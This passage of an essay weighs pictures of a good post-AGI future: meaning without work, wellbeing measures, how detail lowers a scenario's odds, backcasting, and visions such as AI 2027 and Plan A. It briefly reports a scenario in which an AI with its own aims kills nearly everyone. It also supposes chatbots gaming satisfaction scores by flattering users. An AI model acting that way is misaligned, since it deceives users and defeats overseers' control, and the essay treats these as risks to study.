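People care more about how they compare with others in some things than in others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. About half preferred earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both. Concern about position was strongest for attractiveness and a supervisor's praise, and weakest for holidays. The sample was small, came from one unusual institution and answered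 hypothetical questions. But if most people are similar, a rich society could make nearly everyone better off by giving them more free time, while much of any extra income could easily go on competing for the same houses.

Realistic simulations might supply some positional goods, for example by giving someone in a city flat a perfect copy of a scenic view. But they would not satisfy someone who wants to own a house that the neighbours can't have, because the neighbours could have the same simulation.

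### A life without necessary work

Income and houses are only part of a good life. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that forecasts of output after AGI are very sensitive to economists' assumptions, and also objects to economists' goals. A model whose only goal is consumption, total utility or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified. Two societies could have the same income per person, equally shared, while people in one spent their days with friends and people in the other rarely left their rooms.

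In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", with technology close to its limits, in which AI does everything better than people can. People without jobs would still have hobbies, exercise, study and children to raise, but Bostrom argues that much of this could lose its point as well. There is less reason to jog if a pill makes you just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge in your head. Even a parent might wonder whether a robot would be better at calming a child.

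His reply has five parts. People could still feel great pleasure and have rich, beautiful experiences. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. They could also have purposes that come from their ties to other people and traditions, such as singing at a grandmother's funeral because she wanted them to, which a machine with a better voice couldn't do for them.

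The artificial goals are the most controversial part. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and suggested in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a utopia would do nothing but play games. But he imagined some of them deciding that such a life was hardly worth living. They would persuade themselves that houses built by people were better than those built by computers, so that building could feel necessary again. Korinek and Suh's nostalgic jobs might partly depend on a similar belief.

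Thomas Hurka, another philosopher, defends games by arguing that difficulty has value in itself. Climbers could take a helicopter to the top of Everest, but few people think this makes the climb pointless. His argument seems right for people who enjoy a challenge, but it is less reassuring for somebody who wants to be needed, because nobody else's life gets worse if the climber stays at home.

Bernard Williams raised a different worry in 1973, that an endless life would eventually bore anyone whose character stayed the same. Bostrom can answer that technology could remove boredom, but people who need such an adjustment to keep enjoying an activity may reasonably ask whether the activity is any good. His book is also of limited use to a government, because he assumes that AI is safe and the world well governed in order to isolate the question of meaning, and he offers no plan for the decades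 in which some people have lost their work and others have not.

Researchers have studied people who lose their work or no longer need it for money. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile factory closed in 1929. People had far more time to read, yet library loans fell by about half in two years, and many men could hardly say how they had spent their days. But they were also very poor. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. In an American experiment, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure.

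Having money without work seems much better than having neither, but none of these cases tests a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed. The lottery winners and the Americans could go back to work if they got bored, and their neighbours still had jobs. A government that wants to know more could test shorter working weeks across a whole town, where clubs, schools and families would have time to adjust together.

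People would still care about status if jobs disappeared. A society that ranks everyone on a single scale disappoints most of them, however much it produces, because only a few can be near the top. Nozick proposed having many scales. A thousand chess players in one league have one champion, but if they split into fifty clubs of twenty, they have fifty. This helps only if members care about their own club, and an AI system that showed everybody the world rankings every morning would make that less likely. An account of a good future might therefore need to cover how recommendation systems work, which few descriptions of utopia mention.

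Care is the clearest case of work that could stay necessary because people want a person to do it. Suppose 10 million older Americans each have a right to ten hours of human company a week. If each carer works 20 hours a week, that takes 5 million carers. People who already live comfortably on their payments may not want the job, so the government would have to pay carers well, ask everyone to take a turn, or leave the work to relatives, usually women, as most societies do now. If planners promise an end to necessary work without choosing one of these options, many daughters may have as much work as before.

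A machine that does the lifting and washing could leave a daughter more time to talk with her father, or give her a reason to stop visiting. AI companions might help a shy person practise conversation, or replace the friends they would otherwise have made. A society can't order people to love one another, but it can decide whether to keep places where they meet, how much free time parents of young children have in common, and whether a company may design a companion to discourage its users from going out.

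### When does AI "benefit humanity"?

OpenAI's stated mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, a goal few people would object to. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, by Lehman and Ngo, argues that such phrases are too vague to act on. Engineers and legislators need a goal precise enough to turn into code or law. Lehman and Ngo suggest starting with wellbeing. They think democracy, education and economic growth matter only because they affect people's lives, so none of them can replace wellbeing as the final measure.

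Companies already steer their products by what they measure. Time spent on a website is easy to record, so companies have become very good at keeping people there. Good friendships and a sense of purpose are much harder to measure, and one app is only a small part of anyone's life. Lehman and Ngo hope that language models can help, for instance by interviewing users about how a product affects them. They want developers to test models for their effects on wellbeing, then train and deploy them to support it.

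Government economists already put a monetary value on one kind of wellbeing, life satisfaction. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance values a one-point rise on a 0-to-10 scale at about £13,000 per person per year. If an AI tutor raised a million people's satisfaction by a tenth of a point for a year, officials could count the benefit as £1.3 billion and compare it with the cost of a new hospital.

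One objection is that people disagree about what wellbeing is, as Lehman and Ngo admit. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. Others think it is getting what you want, even if it doesn't make you happy, or living by your values. Some psychologists emphasise the needs for autonomy, competence and relationships. Martin Seligman's PERMA framework combines positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement.

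These differences can reverse a decision. Compare two imaginary chatbots, a companion that keeps lonely people amused and a coach that keeps urging them to join a club. Their users score as follows on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Companion | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | 9 | 6 |
| Engagement | 8 | 6 |
| Relationships | 3 | 7 |
| Meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Achievement | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5.8 | 5.6 |
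| Average if relationships count twice | 5.3 | 5.8 |

Even with more accurate scores, a regulator who approved only the better product would have to decide what counts as wellbeing and how to weigh its parts. The regulator would choose the companion if all the scores had equal weight, and the coach if relationships counted twice. A hedonist would choose the companion. Someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what you want would let the users decide, and lonely people might well choose the companion too.

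Self-reports can also mislead. Sen pointed out that people deprived for a long time may learn to want little and report being content. An AI that talks to people every day could lower their expectations far more effectively than poverty does. If a law rewarded high satisfaction scores, a company could train its chatbot to flatter users just before asking how they felt. Life satisfaction scales also have a maximum, so people who already answer 10 can't report further improvement, and a very rich and happy society would learn little from the scales.

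Lehman and Ngo reply that people have always tried to live well without an agreed theory, and that an imperfect measure is workable as long as nobody mistakes it for wellbeing itself. That is a good answer for research and product design, where a company can try several measures and change its mind, but a law that bans products or imposes fines needs more agreement. Regulators could begin with products that do badly on every account of wellbeing, such as a chatbot that leaves people sadder, lonelier and wishing they had never used it. For the companion and the coach, they could require companies to publish the separate scores and let adults choose. Somebody would still have to choose for children, and decide how much friendships count.

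## Does more detail make a picture of the future more useful or only less likely?

A description of a good future must cover many questions, including who can overrule an AI system, what tax pays for everyone's income, and who gets scarce goods such as lakeside houses. Each answer gives officials more detail to use in making policy, but it also makes the description as a whole less likely to be right.

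### What detail does to the odds

Suppose a planner describes a society with ten features, such as a court that can switch off the government's AI, a public fund that pays everyone, and a four-day working week. If each feature has an 80 per cent chance of happening and none affects the others, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A description with only three of the features has a 51 per cent chance of coming true.

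In a real society, the features affect one another. For example, a country with strong courts is more likely to keep its public fund honest. If each feature had a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones were in place, all ten would occur about 60 per cent of the time. So a description whose parts support one another can be much more likely than a random list of the same length. But adding a feature never makes a description more likely, because every society with all ten features also has the first three.

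In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people forget that added detail can't make a prediction more likely. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with an invasion. But the first group was estimating the probability of a suspension with or without an invasion, which can't be lower than the probability of both events.

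Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, which probably made the break easier to imagine, and a good scenario writer supplies reasons for everything. Asking for counts instead of percentages can help. In another of the experiments, about a health survey, 65 per cent of students made the same mistake when they estimated percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted each description. A reader of an AI scenario could first ask in how many of 100 futures a treaty fails for any reason, and then in how many it fails because a spy steals a model.

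Leaving out everything improbable is also a mistake. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed AI scenarios so far. In it, a fictional company's AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, discussed the problem in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). If some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about 67 per cent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably included too few such events.

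They also had to write down details they considered unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the goals the AI develops in the story. Any other specific goals would also have been unlikely, and leaving the goals unspecified would have given critics nothing to dispute.

### What an unlikely story is good for

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts the way schools use fire drills. A school can hold a drill without predicting a particular fire, and the drill may reveal a locked back door, which would matter in almost any fire. Defence planners likewise prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Preparing for a hard case often produces tools that help in easier ones.

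*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five futures built from different combinations of six major uncertainties. It leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy to each future and see how the policy fares. The real future may mix elements of several scenarios, so it would make no sense to give the five probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

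A scenario can also test a particular plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing an AI policy try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At every step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether each government and company is acting on its incentives.

The group found a gap in its plan this way. In a draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best programmers. The group then noticed that the agreement would be far less reliable unless each country could check on the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, and also changed its current policy priorities. The gap was real whether or not the two countries sign such an agreement in the year the story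 gives.

The same test reveals a problem with retraining programmes. A minister might expect retraining to work again because past automation created new jobs for the people it displaced. In a story where AI takes over office work, displaced accountants could become electricians, but the writer has to decide how soon AI researchers will build robots that do electrical work. If the robots arrive in three years and the training takes two, each accountant gets one year of work as an electrician before the robots can do the job.

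"Beat China to AGI" has a similar weakness, because a one-year lead is useful only if somebody knows how to use it. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked whether the winner would sabotage China's laboratories, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth. These are different policies, and some could start a war.

Detail can also expose contradictions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, noticed that people asked about safety often picture AI working under very close human supervision. When the conversation turns to competition, the same people picture AI that thinks far too fast for any supervisor to follow. Each picture is plausible, but anyone writing a story about one laboratory on one afternoon would have to choose between them.

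The writer can find out which assumptions matter by changing one at a time. Moving the summit between America and China from March to June probably makes no difference to the treaty. But the treaty might collapse if a country could hide a third of its chips from inspectors, so research on finding hidden chips deserves money.

A scenario in which a policy succeeds is still weak evidence for it, because a writer can arrange events so that almost any policy works. A reader of the AI Futures Project's article objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which every government follows its interests may be less realistic. The group admits that readers may argue over details that don't matter, and that writers may become too attached to a future they have imagined in detail. It therefore recommends checking policies against several scenarios.

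Failing to write a scenario can be informative, up to a point. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the team tried to give *AI 2027* a good ending in which humanity had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't make the politics believable. A year later, members of the same group published a scenario with a delay of about ten years. The earlier failure showed that a long delay would need unusual political decisions, but it didn't show that one was impossible.

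### Working backwards

In *backcasting*, a planner chooses an end state, asks what would have to happen just before it, and continues backwards until reaching something people can do now. A forecaster instead starts from the present and asks where it is heading. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, named backcasting in 1982. It suits futures that current trends would not produce on their own, probably including most good futures.

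One example is a public fund that pays every American adult $10,000 a year by 2036. Suppose it can safely pay out 4 per cent of its value each year and that, under Altman's proposal, large companies give it shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value annually.

| Date | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 2036 | The fund pays about 270 million adults a total of $2.7 trillion |
| Just before the payment | It owns shares worth $67.5 trillion |
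| 2027 to 2036 | Companies make ten yearly transfers, which give the fund 22 per cent of their shares, and are worth about $300 trillion by the end |
| By 2027 | Congress has passed the law and decided how to value companies that don't trade on a stock exchange |

If those companies are worth $70 trillion today, AI has to more than quadruple their value for the plan to work, unless the government adds money from another source. If the transfers don't start until 2031, the fund will own only 14 per cent by 2036, and the companies will have to be worth about $480 trillion. A government that doubts it can pass the law by 2027 should probably start with cash payments funded by a tax.

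Working back from the fund didn't require an estimate of how likely it is, but it also doesn't show that the fund is a good idea. Planners who work back from one end state can become as attached to it as the Utopian engineers Popper criticised were to theirs. One safeguard is to work back from several end states and begin with steps they share. For example, rules for valuing private companies would help with both a wealth tax and a public fund.

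### What the best-known visions describe

People have published many pictures of a future with advanced AI, and some were not meant as goals. Amodei described what could go right in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Byrnes compared four ideas of success in *Four Visions of Transformative AI Success* (2024). The Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did.

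| Vision | Government | Economy | Social life | Transition path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies leads in AI and shares the benefits with countries that join it | Very fast growth in poor countries, and perhaps a basic income | Better physical and mental health; meaning comes mainly from relationships | Five to ten years of rapid progress once powerful AI exists |
| Byrnes | Describes who is in charge, people or AIs, but few institutions | People may be unable to earn a living | Very little | Some visions are stepping stones to others |
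| Worldbuilding contest | Up to each entrant, within a balance of power | Up to each entrant | Two stories about a day in somebody's life | A yearly timeline to 2045 |
| *AI 2027* | Officials and company leaders vote on whether to slow down | Robots build more robots from 2028 | Very little | Detailed, with two endings |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Existing institutions adapt | AI spreads over decades, and many people work at controlling it | Very little | Gradual, with no single turning point |

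Amodei is most precise about biology, in which he trained. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, and explains that it won't happen overnight because cells still take time to grow and clinical trials still need patients. He is much less definite about work, and leaves out most of what a finance ministry would need. He thinks people may need a new economic system, and that a basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

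Amodei's later essays deal more with how to reach a good society. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that researchers must learn how models work internally before the models become too powerful, and set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) covers dangers humanity must survive first, including AI with its own aims, engineered viruses, dictatorship and mass unemployment. Amodei supports transparency laws, limits on chip exports and progressive taxation. These are steps towards a good society, but he has still not described its institutions in much detail.

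Byrnes's four visions, which he calls caricatures, are AIs that help people do what they want, autonomous AIs that do what they think best, people with greatly enhanced brains, and no transformative AI at all. The visions are useful mainly for research, because each calls for different work. For example, someone who expects autonomous AIs has to work out what values to give them, while someone who expects helpers can leave many of those choices to the people they help. Byrnes has mixed feelings about autonomous AIs but thinks they are probably coming, so he wants more people to prepare for them. A vision can therefore be worth describing carefully even if nobody is sure they want it.

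The contest had the strictest rules. Entrants had to describe a hopeful world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. The world could not have had a major war or global catastrophe before then, and the United States, the European Union and China had to be in a rough balance of power. Each entry had to answer a set of questions and include two short stories, a piece of art or other media, and a timeline from 2022 with at least two events and one statistic for each year.

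That makes nearly 50 events. Even if each had a 95 per cent chance and none affected the others, the chance of all of them happening would be less than 10 per cent. But the timeline required entrants to explain where their institutions came from, and the stories required them to imagine an ordinary day. The rules guaranteed peace, though, so entrants did not have to explain how China and America would avoid a war over AI, which is one of the hardest questions.

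Narayanan and Kapoor give few details about 2045 because they expect much of it to follow from institutions that already exist. They expect adoption to lag far behind progress in AI methods, just as factories were slow to adopt electricity. Hospitals, for example, have good reasons to be slow to adopt software that could kill patients. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

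It is hard to believe both *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, but in November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that companies should be more open, governments should build up expertise, AI should not control critical systems, and a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They also agreed that AGI in the strong sense would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Describing two incompatible futures in detail helped them identify measures that make sense in both.

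### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues included numbers and dates in *AI 2027*, so people can check its predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and found most of the other predictions on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
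| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 measurable predictions equally gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The group was grading its own predictions, but to its credit it reported an error in a graph published with the scenario. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was almost exactly as fast as the group's model had implied, but only two-thirds as fast as the line on the graph. Nobody could have found this error if the group had predicted only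 that AI would "soon transform programming".

At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the changes the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly than before, which would move that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The writers have revised their forecasts in both directions. They say 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and their medians were somewhat later. During 2025 they pushed their forecasts later. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

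*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's median was now November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. All three dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

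These forecasters share a model and much of their evidence, yet their median dates are more than two years apart. Lifland gives a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder arrives before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it arrives after October 2070. Readers who remember only the title of *AI 2027* will have a much more definite date in mind than its writers do.

The most alarming part of the story is still untested. In 2027, China steals the leading company's model, the company's AI turns out to have aims of its own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending it decides not to, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone with a biological weapon. Being roughly right about coding and revenue in 2025 is good evidence that the writers understand the pace of AI development, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will turn against people. It also doesn't refute Narayanan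 and Kapoor, who could accept fast progress in laboratories and still expect slow change in hospitals. The rapid spread of coding agents is a bigger problem for their view. One such product, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year within months of its release.

### The missing years

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) surveys a much wider range of hopeful proposals and sorts them into five clusters:

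| Cluster | Main idea | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | People are so rich that conflict isn't worthwhile, and AI agents make bargains cheap | Defence is easier than attack, and people don't care too much about rank |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and people can leave | Somebody protects exit rights |
| Waypoint futures | Society keeps its options open until people know more, as in viatopia | Waiting doesn't close off the options |
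| Cosmic bargains | Humanity keeps a limited part of the universe and AI takes the rest | People have something to bargain with |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer | There is an answer, and AI can find it without distorting it |

People can combine these. A society might keep its options open for a century, use AI to work out what its members would want, and then permanently choose pluralism.

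The survey also distinguishes visions that describe a destination from those that describe a process for producing good outcomes, which it calls a "generator". A cosmic bargain is a destination because it fixes who gets what. Waypoint futures and the abundance cluster are processes, as is liberal pluralism, which leaves open what the communities will be like. Preference extrapolation is harder to place because Yudkowsky's version begins with a procedure that could end in a very specific result.

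Someone who commits to a destination with ten features succeeds fully only if all ten come about. A process can succeed in many different worlds, so its supporters don't need to say much about daily life. They still have to specify the process itself, and it can fail if any part it needs is missing, such as a fair court or honest elections.

The survey's most important finding is that most visions have no theory of transition. They describe a stable society after AI has transformed the world, but skip the period when AI is taking over AI research, institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and nobody knows who will end up with power. In the abundance cluster, for instance, countries stop fighting because each is rich enough. But if governments expect whoever leads when abundance arrives to stay ahead forever, they have a strong reason to fight over the lead before then, so a peaceful end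 state could make the years before it more dangerous.

This is one writer's judgment, and it draws almost entirely on analytic philosophy and AI safety communities, so other traditions may do better. It is consistent, though, with Amodei's first essay and MacAskill's account of viatopia. The survey also suggests starting with better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking agreements. These would help in nearly all five clusters, much as verification technology helped repair the treaty in the earlier scenario.

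The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to fill in the missing years. It is explicitly a recommendation, which the group calls "Plan A". Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI jointly. They locate about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use billions of copies under heavy guard to work on making more powerful AI safe. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

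The plan describes the society along the way in unusual detail. A citizen's dividend begins at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The fastest industrial growth takes place in special zones that other countries can monitor. Around 2040, governments give AI the final say over nuclear weapons and coups, while people still decide ordinary policy. That would break Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control. A reader would not have discovered this disagreement if both sides had promised only "safe AI that benefits everyone".

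It also explains why the pause can't last forever. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and a country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of the chips might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better methods would eventually let people do the same with ordinary university hardware. A government that disagreed with any of these estimates would know which one to investigate.

The plan is weakest on politics. It has China acting in its own interest, but by design America makes only good decisions. One reader of the announcement pointed out that it doesn't explore what happens if the American government takes over the AI companies, which voters might well demand. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo defends the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme, people can ask whether the proposal would lead to a better outcome than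 the plan.

A transition path is also a chain of events, so each added step makes it less likely. Plan A needs the American government to act, China to agree, inspectors to find the chips, guarded AIs to do honest research, and both governments to keep the agreement until the research succeeds. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan has about a 17 per cent chance of working. Whether it is worth starting therefore depends heavily on what happens if it fails. If the agreement collapses soon after inspectors have found the chips, both countries at least know where most of them are. If it collapses in 2037, each may take control of billions of expert-level AIs and start racing again. Anyone who adopts the plan would need to describe that failure in as much detail as the success.
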